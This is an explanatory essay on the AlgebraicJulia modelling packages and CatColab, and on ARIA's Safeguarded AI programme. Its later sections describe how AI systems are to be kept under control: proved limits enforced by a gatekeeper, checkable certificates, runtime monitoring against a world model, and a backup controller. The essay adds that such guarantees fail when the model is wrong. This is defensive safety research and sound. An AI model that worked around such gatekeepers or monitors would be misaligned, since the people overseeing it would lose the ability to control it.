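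In a stock-flow diagram, a stock is a quantity, a flow moves some of it to another stock, and a link shows that the rate of a flow depends on a stock. Infection, for example, is a flow from S (susceptible) to I (infected), and its rate can be any continuous function of the stocks linked to it. Stock-flow diagrams are also more common in public health than Petri nets, as Nathaniel Osgood and Xiaoyan Li, two epidemiological modellers who worked on COVID-19 in Canada, told Catlab's developers. Together they wrote StockFlow.jl.

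*Compositional Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams* (Baez, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the package. The package's full version adds auxiliary variables for intermediate quantities, sum variables for totals such as N, and flows that enter or leave the model, such as births. An SIR example in *Compositional System Dynamics* (Li, Patterson and colleagues, 2025) has three stocks, two flows, five auxiliary variables, three parameters and one sum variable.

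The 2022 version of StockFlow stored the rate of a flow as an ordinary Julia function, and the schema could not require this function to use only the linked stocks. The code could therefore differ from the mathematics by including a dependence that the diagram did not show.

In AlgebraicDynamics.jl, modellers write the equations themselves and can join components in two ways. *Operadic Modeling of Dynamical Systems* (Libkind, Patterson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of each. In one, a land ecosystem and a river ecosystem share a population of hawks, so the software merges the two hawk variables and adds their rates of change. In the other, infected people travel between three cities, each with its own SIR model. Each city keeps its own variables and passes signals to the others. These signals can go in one direction only, and if city 3 receives none, its epidemic never starts.

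| Model | Package | Rates | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri net | AlgebraicPetri.jl | A constant times the inputs | Chemical reactions, simple epidemics |
| Stock-flow diagram | StockFlow.jl | Any continuous function of linked stocks | Public health |
| Systems that share variables | AlgebraicDynamics.jl | Any equations | Several processes that affect one population |
| Systems that pass signals | AlgebraicDynamics.jl | Any equations with inputs and outputs | Travel between cities |

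### Composing first or interpreting first

We obtained the SIR equations by gluing the nets and then applying mass action, but we can also do this in the opposite order. The infection net alone gives dS/dt = −βSI and dI/dt = βSI. The recovery net alone gives dI/dt = −γI and dR/dt = γI. If we now treat the two I's as one variable and add their rates of change, we get the same three equations as before. Writing F for the interpretation and X · Y for the composite of X and Y, we have

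`F(X · Y) = F(X) · F(Y)`

This means that F is a functor, which Baez and colleagues prove for stock-flow diagrams. The rate of change of a stock is a sum over its flows, and gluing two diagrams combines their sums. A team can therefore develop one component separately and know which terms it will contribute to the full model.

The guarantee covers the equations but not necessarily their numerical solution. In a one-day step of Euler's method, infection alone raises I by 2.97 and recovery alone lowers it by 1, so the net increase is again 1.97. If we solve each part exactly, infection alone raises I by 3.45 over the day and recovery alone lowers it by 0.95. The net increase is then 2.50, but solving the full model exactly gives 2.17. In the 2021 paper, Libkind and colleagues prove that Euler's method respects composition when systems share variables, and note that many standard methods do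 not. For those methods, we should compose the whole model before solving it.

The guarantee also does not cover whether the components are right or whether we connected them correctly. If we give the recovery net its own variable, J, instead of I, the software returns a valid model with four species in which infected people never recover. We can also merge species that should stay separate. If I means "infectious" in one component and "infected, including people who are still incubating the disease" in another, the labels match and the composition succeeds. Types would not prevent this, because both species represent people.

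A University of Florida tutorial for Decapodes.jl, the physics package, deliberately combines a model of plants and water with an incorrect model of how the water flows. The wiring diagram specifies only that the two models share the same two variables, so it would look the same with a correct flow model.

Wrong rates can be harder to notice. In their epidemic paper, Libkind and colleagues present a malaria model with components for humans, mosquitoes and bites. The infection dies out when the bites follow mass action, but settles at a constant level when they follow the Ross–Macdonald equations, a standard malaria model. Libkind and colleagues conclude that mass action does not fit this problem.

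However, their code divides both mass-action rates by the human population of 2,000 without multiplying them by the number of susceptible humans or mosquitoes, which the Ross–Macdonald version does. While infections are rare, humans therefore catch malaria about 2,000 times more slowly than in the Ross–Macdonald version, and mosquitoes about 1,000 times more slowly. The disease died out because of these low rates. Mass action is still a poor choice here, because infections would grow without limit if the rates were corrected.

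### What the applications found

The best-known application is a COVID-19 model by Osgood and Li. Saskatchewan used the original for daily reports, and the Public Health Agency of Canada used it for weekly reports on all ten provinces. Baez and colleagues rebuilt a simplified version in StockFlow from three parts: the course of the disease with hospital care, vaccination, and infection without symptoms. They simulated the resulting nine-stock model with parameters for Canada. This version demonstrates composition, but it isn't the one the agencies relied on, and it leaves out deaths and transmission by people without symptoms.

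Libkind and colleagues converted the vaccination model's composite net into the format of Catalyst, a Julia package for reaction networks, and fitted it to five months of data on COVID-19 infections in the US state of Georgia. The fit was poor, and the estimated initial population was off by about a factor of ten. They suggest that modelers could respond to such a mismatch by changing individual components, without writing new fitting code.

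They also calculated how strongly each rate affects the share of people who are not infectious over the pandemic. The infection and recovery rates among the unvaccinated had the largest effects, at −0.085 and 0.053, compared with 0.004 for the vaccination rate. These values come from the same poor fit, so they are weak evidence about vaccination policy.

In 2021, Daniel Citron and colleagues combined disease models with travel models by hand. Stratifying the corresponding Petri nets with pullbacks gave the same equations for the SIR and SIS models (in SIS, people can catch the disease again), except that they used total numbers instead of proportions.

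In physics, *Decapodes* (2024) compares simulations from the Decapodes package with those from SU2, an established solver, on heat transfer between fluids and solids and on flows driven by buoyancy. Its conclusion calls Decapodes a viable approach and says it has "drastically reduced" the time to a first simulation of a new model, but gives no figure. *Porous Convection in the Discrete Exterior Calculus with Geometric Multigrid* (2025) adds a method that solves the equations on coarser and finer meshes. The code is now part of Decapodes, and the next goal is to combine different physical domains and scales in one simulation.

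In other work from 2025, Li and colleagues also store causal loop diagrams, which show whether one variable raises or lowers another, and can derive them from more detailed diagrams. Their examples, such as a smoking model with four variables and five links, illustrate the method but do not test its benefits. *Distributed Multi-agent Coordination over Cellular Sheaves* (2025) uses a related idea for teams of agents. In a wiring diagram, components that share a variable have a single copy of it. In this paper, each agent can keep its own copy, and the agents solve an optimisation problem with a constraint that makes the copies agree.

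No published study seems to measure whether modellers work faster or make fewer mistakes with AlgebraicJulia than with their usual tools. The closest is the comparison with Citron's models, where Libkind and colleagues report that the nets modellers have to write by hand are much smaller, but they did not measure working time or errors.

Uncharted Software's *Uncharted Research* describes a systematic evaluation of Terarium, the workbench the company built for DARPA's ASKEM programme. Terarium can stratify models, but it also extracts models from papers, fits them to data and offers AI assistants, according to DARPA ASKEM's *Integrated HMI System*. An evaluation of the whole platform therefore cannot isolate the effect of composition.

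Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani (2026) used a more suitable design in *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents*, although for a different tool, the Python library Epydemix. Over 50 sessions and five modelling tasks, they compared AI agents that used the library directly with agents that used an added layer that checks a scenario description before running it. A similar trial could give modellers the same tasks in AlgebraicPetri and in hand-written differential equations, and compare their times and errors.

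## Why ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme cited acsets, and what followed

In 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on mathematical safety guarantees for AI systems. Before an AI system could run a power grid, for example, someone would have to prove that it is unlikely to cause a blackout, and that proof would require a mathematical model of the grid. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, looked to category theory for a language for writing such models. The research questions in his programme plan begin with acsets.

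### What TA1 had to express

Developers usually test an AI system with a set of questions, or have skilled users try to provoke unsafe behaviour. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the programme's original thesis, Dalrymple argues that both methods cover only the situations that somebody tried. He proposes a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only within limits that somebody has proved it will respect under all plausible starting conditions.

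Technical Area 1 (TA1) was to build the language and tools for these proofs. The language had to cover world models, which describe how the AI system's surroundings behave; specifications, which state what must not happen; and proof certificates, which are evidence in a form that a simple, trusted program can check.

The SIR model can illustrate all of these, although it contains no AI system. Take the town from the previous section, with 990 susceptible and 10 infected people, β = 0.0003 and γ = 0.1. The equations are the world model. A specification could be that at most 310 people are infected at any one time. For a certificate, we can use the quantity

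`Q = S + I − (γ/β) ln S`

Q's rate of change is −γI + (γ/β)βI = 0, so Q keeps its starting value. For a fixed Q, I is largest when S = γ/β, or about 333, which gives a peak of 304 infected people. Although finding Q takes some ingenuity, a few lines of calculus are enough to check it. Dalrymple wants AI systems to find quantities like Q, and nobody has to trust those systems if a simple program can check the result.

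Real specifications are harder to write. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the specification limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. This involves probabilities and a comparison with events that did not happen.

The language also had to handle Knightian uncertainty, where we know which values are possible but not how likely they are. If we only know that β lies between 0.0003 and 0.0004, a guarantee must hold for the worst case, β = 0.0004, where the peak is 406 people. Dalrymple wanted a single framework for this and ordinary probability. He also wanted to allow continuous and even infinite-dimensional state spaces, as long as they are σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact spaces cover them. The plane is an example, since discs of radius 1, 2, 3 and so on cover it.

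Finally, models from different fields had to work together because, for instance, a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. Dalrymple's list of modelling languages to unify includes differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets and Bayesian networks. Dalrymple (2024) wrote in *Programme Discussion Report* that existing languages for simulating physical systems, such as Modelica, were inadequate even for expressing probabilistic models of real systems or tracking changes to them.

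### The question about acsets

Appendix A of the thesis contains questions from before the programme's first workshop, in December 2023. The first is a request for "a natural framework, along the lines of ACSets", with three additions. Schemas should be "first-class citizens", so that programs can store and change them like any other data. The framework should also combine tables with algebraic data types, which can express alternatives such as "a number or a text", and provide version control for changes to types and schemas.

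Catlab had some of this. Its dynamic acsets keep the schema as an ordinary value, and data migration moves data to a new schema. But Dalrymple was asking for a new framework and did not propose to adopt Catlab. His second question is how acsets relate to several kinds of diagrams for systems, and whether one framework could include them all.

The thesis's citation for acsets is numbered 40, but number 40 in its source list is a paper on probability and nondeterminism. The acsets paper by Patterson, Lynch and Fairbanks is number 45.

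### What Lynch thought acsets lacked

Owen Lynch, one of that paper's three authors, spoke at the workshop on 7 December 2023. He credited acsets with generic implementations of limits, colimits and rewriting, and listed four shortcomings. *Structured Version Control via Combinatorial Data Structures* (Lynch, 2023) describes each shortcoming only briefly, but the road map from the second section shows what they mean in practice.

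An acset has no place for information about the whole model, such as its name. We could add a table called Map with a single row, but the schema cannot require that there be only one row, so putting two road maps together gives a map with two names.

A structure made of several acsets loses its hierarchy when it is encoded as a single acset. For example, a homomorphism between two graphs can be encoded as an acset with two edge tables, two vertex tables, and references between them. The schema lists all four tables side by side, without marking which ones make up each graph.

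Acsets also do not support recursive structures, such as a formula built from smaller formulas. Rows in a table of formulas could refer to other rows in the same table, but the schema would not stop a formula from containing itself.

The last problem is how to store lists and alternatives. Driving directions might consist of road 1, the text "stop for petrol" and road 2. A reference can only point to one row of one table, so we would have to store the directions as attribute data. Catlab would not treat the numbers in them as references to roads. If we deleted road 1, road 2 would be renumbered as road 1, but the directions would still contain a 2.

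Lynch proposed to replace the schema with a type in a richer type theory. The theory has a special class of finite types, which play the role of tables. In his notation, a road map with a name and directions could look like this:

```
RoadMap = finexists (V, E). {
    name       : String,
    src        : E -> V,
    tgt        : E -> V,
    length     : E -> Float,
    directions : List (E + String)
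}
```

In the first line, every road map has its own finite sets V and E. `E + String` means "a road or a text". Lynch expected that combining recursive types, such as lists, with his theory would take further work.

A function out of a finite type is a list of values, which a program can easily save and compare. Since every function in `RoadMap` starts from a finite type, a road map is ordinary data and can be part of a larger structure. A homomorphism can then have one field for its source map and one for its target map, which preserves the hierarchy.

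The same design was meant to provide version control. If two people each add a road to their own copy of our map, row numbers would label two different roads as number 3. Lynch gives each part a permanent, globally unique identifier and marks deleted parts as dead, so merging two copies means taking their union. Attribute values need another rule. If one person changes a length from 6 to 7 and the other changes it to 8, the merge has to record a conflict.

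All this was a plan, and Lynch wanted to work out the theory before writing a program that generates data types for Rust, Python, Julia and other languages. Appendix A also includes a question from the workshop that closely resembles his proposal, with finite types that correspond to sets of row numbers. The idea came up again at a meeting in March 2024, but Dalrymple lists it among the topics that did not get a session.

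### How AlgebraicJulia compares with the requirements

ARIA then funded 22 projects under TA1.1, the theoretical part of TA1, including one at Topos Research UK, the Topos Institute's British branch. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on these grants, David Jaz Myers leads the project, working with Lynch, Sophie Libkind and David Spivak at Topos and James Fairbanks at the University of Florida. Three of the five are among the core AlgebraicJulia contributors named in the first section. The team is extending double categorical systems theory, a general theory of how systems compose, and developing data formats for storing models.

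Lynch is also part of Sam Staton's project at Oxford, which covers uncertainty and version control. Matteo Capucci is working on logics for specifications, and Mirco Giacobbe on certificates for probabilistic systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page later listed 15 of the 22 projects as active, including these four.

| Requirement | What AlgebraicJulia's software does | Theory in the ARIA projects |
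|---|---|---|
| Composition | Joins Petri nets, stock-flow diagrams and dynamical systems | One theory for many kinds of systems (Myers) |
| Probability | Simulates Petri nets at random, without proven bounds | Random processes as world models (Staton) |
| Knightian uncertainty | No dedicated package | Bounds on unknown probabilities (Staton) |
| Continuous state spaces | Solves differential equations, including equations over space | Systems with both discrete and continuous change (Myers) |
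| Specifications | Restricts a model's structure with schemas and type nets, but not its behaviour | Logics for the behaviour of systems (Capucci) |
| Certificates | Outside Catlab's scope | Certificates for probabilistic systems (Giacobbe) |
| Version control | Saves files and migrates data between schemas | Version control based on a model's meaning (Staton) |

AlgebraicJulia is strongest at composing models. It can build and solve the SIR model for our town, but a person or another program has to find Q and check the bound of 304. The last column describes research aims, and any results would still need to be implemented.

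### CatColab

While ARIA was choosing theory projects, Topos was building a new application, CatColab. Most AlgebraicJulia packages require users to learn Julia and a good deal of category theory, which had kept the audience small. Topos had hoped that others would build simpler applications on top of the packages, but only one appeared, a stock-flow editor called ModelCollab, because the people who might have built more faced the same learning curve. *Introducing CatColab* (Topos Institute, 2024) gives this as the reason for building CatColab. Patterson (2024), in *CatColab*, describes the aim as making such modelling accessible to people with no training in category theory.

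A user starts a notebook and chooses a "logic", such as stock-flow diagrams or database schemas. To build the SIR model, they add a cell for each stock and each flow, then link stocks to the flows whose rates they affect. The interface offers only elements from the chosen logic. A separate tab shows the model as a diagram and runs analyses. Users cannot edit the diagram directly, because Topos thinks graphical editors become unwieldy for complex logics and make structural changes hard to track. Several people can edit a notebook at once.

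Each logic is one of Lambert and Patterson's "double theories", a kind of double category, which has two kinds of arrows instead of one. This saves work when different fields use the same mathematics. For instance, biologists draw networks of genes that promote or inhibit each other, and system dynamics modellers draw causal loop diagrams. Both consist of positive and negative links, so CatColab uses the same logic for both and only presents them differently.

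Homomorphisms are also more flexible in CatColab than in Catlab, where a homomorphism between two graphs sends every edge to a single edge. In CatColab, a homomorphism can send a link to a chain of links. The software can therefore find reinforcing feedback loops of any length by searching for just one small pattern, in which A raises B and B raises A.

CatColab keeps much of AlgebraicJulia's mathematics but little of its code. CatColab's core is written in Rust and runs in the user's browser. Database schemas were among its first five logics, and Topos planned to let users fill any model with data. A schema filled with data would be an acset. Topos also planned translations between logics, for example from a stock-flow diagram with signs on its flows to a causal loop diagram. These would resemble data migrations but would move whole models from one modelling language to another.

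Carlson (2025) announced the first alpha release in *CatColab 0.2* and invited scientists to explore using it. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) also covers version 0.3, which had no announcement of its own.

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hummingbird | October 2024 | Five logics and real-time collaboration |
| 0.2 Wren | February 2025 | Storing and sharing models |
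| 0.4 Robin | January 2026 | Compositional notebooks, new analyses of Petri nets |
| 0.5 Sandpiper | March 2026 | Petri nets that share species |
| 0.6 Starling | June 2026 | Stock-flow diagrams that share stocks, polynomial differential equations, notebook history |

In CatColab 0.6, users can compose models in every logic by sharing variables, and CatColab can draw the result as an undirected wiring diagram. Users can also enter differential equations directly, as long as the right-hand sides are polynomials. The SIR equations meet this condition, but if births or deaths change the total population N, the rate βSI/N is not a polynomial. The service that calls Catlab turns a diagram over a schema into tables of data, which is a first step towards acsets in CatColab.

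The new history feature stores snapshots of a notebook, so users can undo changes or return to an earlier state. This is simpler than the merging that Lynch had planned. None of the additions in version 0.6 concerns specifications or certificates. Topos Institute's list of posts up to 9 November 2026 shows no later release, but includes two autumn posts on formal modelling with the help of language models.

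ARIA's description of Myers's project does not mention CatColab, but the two are closely linked. John Baez, a mathematician who worked on StockFlow, reported in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) that ARIA largely funded Topos's British branch and that Topos was demonstrating CatColab at a programme meeting. Baez had decided not to take part in the programme, which he thought might make AI better but could also have bad effects.

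### The change of course in 2025 and 2026

The programme originally had a second technical area, in which one organisation was to receive £18 million to train AI systems to build world models and find proofs. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled this award shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway. He thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have won.

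Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she moves the £18 million towards TA1, which now has to serve large numbers of AI agents that write and verify software as well as models. She also considers an international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. ARIA dropped a planned round of applications in areas such as energy and logistics. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, it is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, while the existing TA1 contracts stay the same.

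The mathematical approach remains. Ammann still wants one foundation for many modelling languages, with both kinds of uncertainty and the same broad class of state spaces. Her "bet" is that category theory can provide it, because graphs, Petri nets and electronic circuits are all diagrams in the categorical sense. Her reading list includes CatColab but not the acsets paper. The list is short, so the omission does not show that ARIA rejected acsets.

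Her plans for the software also resemble the old question about acsets. She wants programs, specifications and proofs to be structured data that agents can query, branch and merge. The database would check every change against its rules and require a proof before accepting some changes. Catlab enforces much less, since it lets users add data that violates a schema's equations.

The programme ends in late 2027, which leaves little time for all this. Ink & Switch maintains Automerge, which CatColab uses for real-time collaboration. In *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, Ink & Switch says the programme will probably not achieve all its goals, but thinks its own part can still produce useful open-source components.

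### When the model is wrong

A proof about a model applies to the world only if the model is accurate enough. Suppose we use β = 0.0003 to certify that at most 304 people in our town will be infected at once, but the true value of β is 0.0004. The proof is correct, but the number of infected people reaches 406, above the limit of 310.

Ammann accepts that guarantees hold "relative to a formal model". As AI systems take over the search for proofs, she expects the remaining risk to concentrate in specifications and assumptions, so people have to audit these carefully. TA1 is meant to help by exposing hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Composition may also help, because an auditor can examine one component at a time. But auditors can miss errors even in small models. The malaria model in the previous section had only three components, and its published code still contained wrong infection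 rates.

The programme's other safeguard is to monitor the system while it runs and compare new data with the model. After one day, our model predicts 12.2 infected people, while the town with the higher infection rate has 13.4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. After ten days, the numbers are about 65 and 150, so the error is obvious well before the peak. Because a failure in a power grid may develop too quickly for this, Dalrymple proposed a backup controller that puts safety ahead of performance and takes over when the program cannot verify the main one. Its guarantees would cover a wider range of situations but would still depend on a model.

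The original thesis also narrowed the problem to applications where scientists already understand the system well and small measurement errors do not ruin predictions. Software is a favourable case because its code largely determines what it does, although a proof still depends on assumptions about the hardware. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme in which formally verified software on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. There is no comparable test yet for a certified model of an epidemic or a power grid.
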